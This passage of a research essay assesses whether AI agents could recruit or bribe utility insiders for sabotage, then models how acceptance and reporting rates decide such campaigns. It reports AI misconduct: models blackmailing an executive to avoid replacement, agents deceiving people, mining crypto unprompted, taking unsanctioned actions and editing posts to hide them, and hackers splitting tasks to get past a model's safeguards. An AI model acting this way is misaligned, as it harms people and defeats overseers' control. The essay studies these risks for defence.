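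Another study shows why results about opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and ask them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected most signatures. In the first experiment the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. (That experiment compared only 15 versions, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.)

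The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. If sabotage worked the same way, which nobody has tested, an AI would be better at pushing someone like Rodney Wilkinson into action than at winning over a contented operator. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail fits this pattern. In 2021 he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot had encouraged him. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced him but noted that he had wanted to kill before those conversations.

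None of these experiments shows that an AI could talk an operator into sabotage. Signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and has no downside for the signer except some unwanted email. Participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and the petition study suggests that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle. That would be a serious problem for a recruiter, because under 4 percent of the messages in MITRE's training study got a reply.

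### Whether AI makes people more dishonest

In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 experiments on delegation in Nature. In one task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the result themselves. When an AI reported for them and they could tell it to aim for accuracy, profit or something in between, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. Setting a vague goal seems to let people cheat without explicitly telling the AI to do so.

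This is worrying mainly because it suggests that someone who would never offer a bribe in person might tell an AI to "get access" and not ask how. The employee can't avoid direct involvement in the same way, because they have to open the door or turn the valve.

Research on AI advice is more relevant to the employee. In a 2024 study, Margarita Leib and colleagues gave people advice before a similar die-rolling task. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, and AI-written advice did so about as much as human-written advice, even when participants knew the source. The AI was primitive by current standards, so a modern one might be more effective. But the lies only earned people a little extra money from researchers who could easily afford it, and they harmed no one.

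### Blackmail in the laboratory

Krook cites an experiment that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the AI and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

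The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not show how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. The models may also have responded to signs that the situation was staged. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was a test.

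Anthropic later reported that its models released since late 2025 almost never blackmailed anyone in this kind of test. But newer models are also better at recognising tests, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real office.

These experiments had no human victims, so they can't show whether a real person would have given in. The models also pressured the executive to cancel a decision he was entitled to cancel. A recruiter would be demanding that the victim commit a serious crime, and the victim could go to the police instead.

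### Paying them

An agent needs money to pay an insider, and the simplest source is a user who has given it a card or a cryptocurrency wallet. It might also try to earn some. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME, an agent built by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, which set off security alarms. There is no sign that it did so in order to pay anyone.

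Sending money is becoming easy for software. According to Currency, more than 100 million payments have gone through x402, a standard that lets software pay without a human confirming each transaction. Google's system keeps a sealed record linking each purchase to the user's instruction. But Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that tracing a purchase doesn't stop an agent from buying something the user never approved. Tracing would help the police afterwards, as it did when the FBI followed bitcoin payments to the phone shop manager Jonathan Katz. Tracing is therefore a bigger threat to the employee, who has a name and a bank account, than to the AI.

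It is harder to convince recruits that they will be paid. RentAHuman has an escrow service, but workers can still do a job and get nothing. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Thirty-five of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no worker officially assigned. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. An unpaid plant operator would have more at stake than an hour's lost work, having already committed a crime, and so would want a large deposit, as Joe Tidy did when he was feigning interest in Medusa's offer.

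An AI that does have money may be careless with it. In February 2026 a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled its own cryptocurrency, sent tokens worth about $442,000 to a stranger who had asked for money. MetaTrader's *Solana Beggar Scores $442K From AI Agent Error* reports speculation that the bot had misread a decimal place. In the following hours, according to ForkLog, the bot set people tasks such as throwing a stone into a river, and sent some of them $500 in tokens after they supplied photos or videos. So an AI can pay strangers for physical acts, at least when the acts are trivial and legal. But employees could take its money and do nothing, the same risk Kriuchkov's group feared.

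### Keeping them

An insider who is preparing sabotage may need steady support, as Wilkinson did from his ANC handler, Aboobaker Ismail. There is little evidence on whether an AI could do Ismail's job. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Claude managed real employees with the owners' permission. This shows that people will take instructions from an AI over time. But these employees had an ordinary job, and could complain to a human or quit without fear of prison. The power to fire someone would also be of little use to a recruiter, because an accomplice might want to leave anyway.

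A recruiter also has to check the work. Software can do this for simple tasks. For example, one automated system on RentAHuman had workers phone an organisation and send back structured answers. An agent could confirm a large blackout from the news, but it would have trouble confirming that an employee had left a gate unlocked. It might ask for a photo, which would create evidence against the employee and give them another reason to hesitate.

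### Agents that have paid or pressured people without permission

The best-known early example is less impressive than it sounds because the AI deceived its helper and had help from a researcher. In 2023 researchers at ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had OpenAI's GPT-4 use a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The model told the worker that it had poor eyesight. When it later got stuck on another CAPTCHA, a researcher replaced part of its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again.

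Agents have since paid people without anyone's approval, but only in trivial ways. In 2025 a Washington Post writer asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. According to the AI Incident Database, it bought a dozen and paid somebody to deliver them, for $31 in all. The delivery worker was just doing their usual job.

Krook describes an agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer saw this as an attempt to pressure him into accepting the code by shaming him. It is unclear how independently the agent acted. Solvea, a company that sells AI receptionists, writes that a human had apparently given the agent its core instructions, including one to push back when necessary, but that the agent may have added some of its own.

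Nobody instructed the agents in AISI's test to deceive anyone. The institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into the software project. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people and tried to get them to run malicious code.

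Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). AISI doesn't know whether the agent treated the people it contacted as real.

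The incident is important evidence that an agent may try to use people to finish an unrelated task. It is much weaker evidence about bribery, because the agent offered no money and tried to get the maintainer to approve the code without realising what it did, whereas a bribed insider helps knowingly. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases had been close calls in which the outcome depended on human vigilance.

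Wider searches have found plenty of disobedience but nothing closer to recruiting an insider. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 posts on X containing records of conversations with AI systems. They identified 698 incidents of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers don't share) or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But this method only finds behaviour that a user noticed and chose to post, so it would probably miss an employee taking a bribe from an AI.

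### Who is guilty when an AI hires someone

Krook asks who would be criminally liable if an AI agent hired people to carry out parts of a crime, focusing mostly on English law. Under an old principle, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is an "innocent agent" and isn't guilty of it. In one case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. Someone an AI pays to rent a van or photograph a building might also be an innocent agent.

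In the poisoning case the husband could be convicted, but with an AI there may be nobody to convict. Krook considers four parties (the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker) in five scenarios, which gives 20 possible outcomes. Only one clearly leads to liability, when a user deliberately has the AI commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, or whether they were negligent, and nine lead to no liability.

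That tally overstates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which no court can convict in any scenario. Another is an anonymous user, whom the law doesn't excuse but the police can't find. The more troubling case is an AI that goes beyond a harmless instruction and commits a crime neither its user nor its developer intended.

This gap hardly matters for a bribed insider. An operator who takes money from a stranger to disable an alarm knows it is wrong, and is liable whether a person or an AI made the offer. Deliberately not asking questions might not protect the operator, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. The innocent-agent principle would protect an employee whom an AI had tricked, for example by posing as the plant's own maintenance contractor.

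An untraceable AI could leave a knowing recruit worse off than a human gang would. Krook points out that the police would have a strong incentive to pursue the worker if they could identify no one else. A caught employee often has accomplices to testify against in return for a shorter sentence, but someone recruited by an AI might have nobody to name.

Krook proposes making it a crime to deliberately bypass an AI model's safeguards, and holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which means they could be guilty without intending any harm. Strict liability for workers could backfire, because a worker who begins to suspect that an AI has used them is a valuable witness, but is less likely to call the police if the call amounts to a confession.

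### What an AI gains and loses by not being a person

An AI recruiter could be more patient than a human one. Medusa's recruiter lost his temper with Joe Tidy after three days and ruined his own attempt. A single AI could also write to every member of staff in their first language and adjust the offer to each, whereas Kriuchkov's group had to send a Russian speaker to Nevada to approach a Russian-speaking employee.

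Contacting employees at scale also has drawbacks for the attacker. More employees can report the approach, and thousands of similar messages are easier for an email provider or an AI developer to spot than a private conversation in person.

An AI agent could partly make up for having no body by hiring someone to meet people in person. A listing on RentAHuman asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face. João Roque's recruiter met him at a bar in São Paulo, and an AI could in principle send somebody to do the same. But a go-between, like a hired gang, could cheat the AI or inform on it. If the go-between knew about the plot, the AI would have to recruit a second willing person in addition to the insider.

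The developer's safeguards are probably the biggest obstacle for an AI that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can train the AI to refuse, and can also watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts behind them. Determined users sometimes get around these safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in 2025, hackers backed by the Chinese state posed as security testers and split their work into harmless-looking pieces to get Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign only after a few of the attacks had succeeded. Developers can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

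Agents haven't been very good at hiding from monitoring so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it. METR relied mostly on what companies had published, so it can't rule out worse cases that the companies missed or didn't disclose.

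Monitoring also has to be quick. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, but general security software didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of the alarm, and this was soon enough because the maintainer had refused. A similar three-day delay could give a recruiter enough time to get a login from a willing employee.

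## How acceptance and reporting rates decide a recruitment campaign

A recruiter who approaches employees one after another succeeds if someone accepts the offer before anyone reports it. At any one site, the outcome depends on how the acceptance rate compares with the reporting rate, and contacting thousands of people hardly helps. Starting again at another site, where employees haven't heard about the earlier approaches, helps much more. In the illustrative model below, where 1 percent of people accept and 20 percent report, the recruiter succeeds at a single site about 5 percent of the time, but at one or more of twenty sites about 62 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real acceptance rate, so these figures show how the rates interact and are not estimates of the risk.

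### The race at one site

Let p be the chance that a person accepts the offer and r the chance that they report it. Anyone else ignores or quietly refuses it, and the recruiter tries the next person. The model assumes that people decide independently, that a report ends the campaign at that site, and that the recruiter never runs out of staff to ask.

Call the recruiter's chance of eventually succeeding S. The first person accepts with probability p, and the recruiter has won. They report with probability r, and the recruiter has lost. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p − r, the recruiter moves on to the second person with the same chance S as before. This gives

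S = p + (1 − p − r)S

which simplifies to

S = p / (p + r)

With p at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, S is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. People who neither accept nor report don't affect S because they only delay the result. The delay is short, since the first acceptance or report comes after about five approaches on average.

The volume view's arithmetic uses a plant with 300 staff and an acceptance rate of one in 1,000. A 20 percent reporting rate cuts the recruiter's chance of success at that plant from about 25 percent to about 0.5 percent.

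### Twenty sites, or two recruits

Suppose the recruiter runs the same campaign at twenty sites that don't share reports. The chance of failing at each site is 20/21, so the chance of failing at all of them is (20/21)^20, or about 38 percent, which leaves a 62 percent chance of at least one success. If the first report warns every site and they all shut the recruiter out, the twenty sites behave like one large site and the chance of success stays at 4.8 percent.

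Under a two-person rule, the recruiter needs two insiders at the same site to accept before anyone reports an approach. The chance of this is 4.8 percent of 4.8 percent, or about 0.23 percent, at any one site. Across twenty sites that don't share warnings, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 4.4 percent.

| Reporting rate | Recruits needed at the same site | One site | Twenty sites, no shared warnings | Twenty sites, first report warns all |
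|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4.8% | 62% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.23% | 4.4% | 0.23% |
| 2% | 1 | 33% | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 2% | 2 | 11% | 91% | 11% |

How well the two-person rule works depends heavily on the reporting rate. When 20 percent report, the rule cuts the recruiter's chance across twenty sites from 62 to 4.4 percent. When only 2 percent report, the recruiter still has a 91 percent chance under the rule, because needing to succeed twice does little to stop a recruiter who succeeds a third of the time.

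An average reporting rate can also be misleading. If staff at ten of the sites report 38 percent of offers and staff at the other ten report 2 percent, the average is still 20 percent, but the chance of at least one success rises from 62 to about 99 percent. Nearly all of the danger comes from the ten sites with low reporting, so an industry would gain more by improving its worst sites than its best.

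### Reporting rates in practice

In MITRE's two tests, between about 30 and 55 percent of suspicious approaches led to a report. Reporting rates in ordinary workplaces seem to be much lower. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff reported 5.62 percent of them. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, quoted by DomainTools, gives a similar base reporting rate of 5 percent, and a rate of about 21 percent for people who had recently been trained.

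In the model, with p still at 1 percent, raising r from 5 to 21 percent would cut the recruiter's chance at one site from about 17 to 4.5 percent. But reporting a phishing email is a different decision from reporting a bribe. Many people don't notice that an email is fake, but an employee knows something is wrong when a stranger offers them $50,000 to unlock a gate, which should make reports more likely. On the other hand, the employee may fear the recruiter or worry about coming under suspicion.

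Dutch research on cocaine smuggling suggests how strong these pressures can be where bribery is a familiar problem. In *Drug-related corruption at Schiphol Airport and the Port of Rotterdam*, Zürcher, Pardal and colleagues (2024) found that tough working conditions and a shared background among airport staff can create a closed culture in which few people report wrongdoing, and that fear of what colleagues would think can deter reporting at the port. Experts ranked staff who look away under pressure from workmates among the most serious corruption threats at both places. The study relied on expert judgement and gives no reporting rate, but it gives reason to doubt that r would be high in a close-knit workforce.

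A utility that asks its managers to estimate the reporting rate, r, will probably get too high a number. A KPMG study for the Dutch government found that managers were considerably more positive than their staff about how openly teams could discuss integrity dilemmas.

Paying people to report may not help either. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,554 employees of one company with three simulated phishing emails over six weeks and found no observable benefit from rewarding those who reported them. Periodic reminders of the threat made employees less likely to fall for the emails. Undercover tests look more promising. DCAF (2021), a Geneva-based centre that studies the governance of police and armed forces, writes that New York police officers reported substantially more bribery attempts after the department began testing them. Reports from Moldova's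 officials also rose substantially after testing began, and according to U4 the customs service made 59 of the 176 reports there in 2014.

### Passing a warning to the next site

American defence contractors with classified contracts report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which pools the reports. It received nearly 24,000 in the 2021 fiscal year, according to HSToday. The agency picked out thousands that probably involved a foreign attempt to get secret information or compromise an employee. It also uses its findings to advise contractors, and one campaign urges them to watch for approaches through paid consultations and business partners and to train their staff accordingly.

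An analysis of a year's reports is useful for training, but it comes too late to stop a recruiter who is already writing to the next company. WaterISAC's alert to water utilities about LockBit was quicker, but LockBit's advertisement was already public. Warning other companies about a private offer made at one operator is harder, because the employee has to report it, the employer has to be willing to tell its peers, and the police may want everyone to keep quiet. In the Tesla case, nineteen days passed between the offer and Kriuchkov's arrest. A public warning during that time might have protected other companies, but it would also have alerted him.

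Dutch Customs sends its staff short, anonymised accounts of serious breaches, and managers ask their teams whether the officer involved should have reported the situation, and when (Bak, 2025, *Building awareness of the risk of criminal infiltration*). Utilities could exchange similar accounts without embarrassing anyone.

Co-operation between organisations is harder. Customs officers, prosecutors, port police and financial investigators in Rotterdam have gathered intelligence together for more than 25 years, and their joint team makes most of the port's drug seizures. Yet *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam* (Kassa and Costa, 2025) describes information sharing as critical and challenging in a port with so many companies and agencies.

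No published figure seems to exist for how often a solicitation reported at one power or water company leads to a warning at another. But even unreliable sharing would help. If the recruiter approaches the twenty sites one at a time, and each report has a 50 percent chance of warning all the others, the chance of at least one success falls from 62 percent to about 9 percent. If each report has only a 10 percent chance of warning the others, the chance of at least one success falls to about 32 percent.

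These figures optimistically assume that a warned site can shut the recruiter out. The recruiter can return under another name, and an employee who wants the money may ignore a warning. If the first report instead raised the reporting rate at the other sites to 50 percent, the recruiter would still have about a 35 percent chance of success. A good warning should therefore describe the method and the request, since a name or an account is easy to replace.

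Recruiters can also move to targets that don't receive the warnings. Zürcher and colleagues report signs that tighter controls in Rotterdam are pushing traffickers towards other ports. If twenty utilities warn one another about a recruiter, the recruiter may approach a different utility, perhaps a small one that belongs to no network.

### Where the model fails

In the model, the recruiter approaches people one at a time, but an AI could write to all 300 employees at once. With p at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, about three would accept and about 60 would report, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 95 percent. The outcome would then depend on whether a recruit acts before the employer responds. A recruit who only has to hand over a password may well act in time. Someone who has to reach a valve on a later shift probably won't, because after 60 reports the employer would have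 good reason to put a second person beside each operator.

Recruiters don't choose people at random either, so differences between individuals matter. If the choice were random, only the averages would affect the result. Some people report much more often than others. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had reported one test email reported the next 42.63 percent of the time, compared with 4.11 percent for everyone else. A recruiter who could avoid the habitual reporters would raise the chance of success at that university from about 15 percent to about 20 percent, again with p at 1 percent. Finding people who are unusually likely to accept would help the recruiter more, but psychologists can't yet identify them.

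The recruiter may also adapt to the defences. Kassa and Costa describe this in Rotterdam, where better detection of drugs has made traffickers more dependent on insiders. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) simulates an attacker who weighs the chances of success and detection under each defence before deciding whether to act. This makes the model more realistic, but its probabilities come from the defender's judgement, so it can't supply the missing data.

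Employees can also influence how their colleagues respond to a recruiter. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing experiment with more than 13,000 emails, was designed to limit employees' chances to warn one another. In a real campaign, talk among colleagues helps the employer, because one suspicious employee can alert a whole team. It can also help the recruiter, as at AT&T, where Fahd asked his first recruit to bring in others. If a recruit approaches a friend who is as likely to accept as to report, the chance of recruiting two people at one site rises from 0.23 to 2.4 percent. The chance of doing so at one or more of twenty sites rises from 4.4 to about 38 percent.

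The same person's answers to separate approaches are not independent. *Comparative Simulation of Phishing Attacks on a Critical Information Infrastructure Organization* (2024) reports that about 9.5 percent of staff at a Thai critical infrastructure organisation fell for each of two phishing tests, and 1.4 percent fell for both. If the answers had been independent, about 0.9 percent would have fallen for both. The difference is modest, but it suggests that approaching the same person again is less informative than approaching someone new.

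A recruit who accepts may still lose their nerve, get caught or, like the Tesla employee, turn out to be working with the police. If half of those who accept never go through with it, the recruiter's chance falls from 4.8 to about 2.4 percent at one site, and from 62 to about 39 percent across twenty. Threats can raise that chance again. Kassa and Costa found that traffickers sometimes intimidate the customs officers they pay, to make sure they keep cooperating.

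The model doesn't fit deceived insiders, because someone who believes a fake request is genuine has no reason to report it. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives median click rates of 1.4 percent in simulated email attacks and 2 percent in simulated attacks by phone. The model also leaves out victims who realise their mistake and report it afterwards, when the attacker may already have the login.

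### Data that would fix p and r

The reporting rate would be fairly easy to measure. An operator could ask staff to consent to a few test approaches at unannounced times over the next year, then count how many they report. About 400 approaches in total would be enough to estimate a rate near 20 percent to within roughly four percentage points. U4 notes that Moldova told public officials about its tests before they began, so testing can still be useful when people know about it in advance. Advance notice would probably make staff report more than usual, which would inflate the measured rate but also protect the site.

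The acceptance rate is much harder to measure. If 300 people receive an offer and none accept, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people. People who would take a real bribe may also decline to join the study, or refuse the offer because they suspect it is a test.

Pooled incident reports would show what recruiters ask for and how quickly they move from one company to the next, but operators can't calculate the reporting rate, r, from the number of reports alone. If all 24,000 of DCSA's reports described real approaches, there could have been 120,000 approaches at a reporting rate of 20 percent, or 1.2 million at 2 percent. Operators also need to count the people who were approached and didn't report it. When an employee reports an emailed offer, the company can search its mail system for other copies and compare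 the number of recipients with the number of reports.

The best source for both rates would be the recruiter's own messages, which show who refused or didn't reply as well as who accepted. Police sometimes seize such records from human recruiters. An AI recruiter running on a developer's servers could leave a complete set of messages, and the developer could calculate p and r for a real campaign by matching them with the employers' reports.
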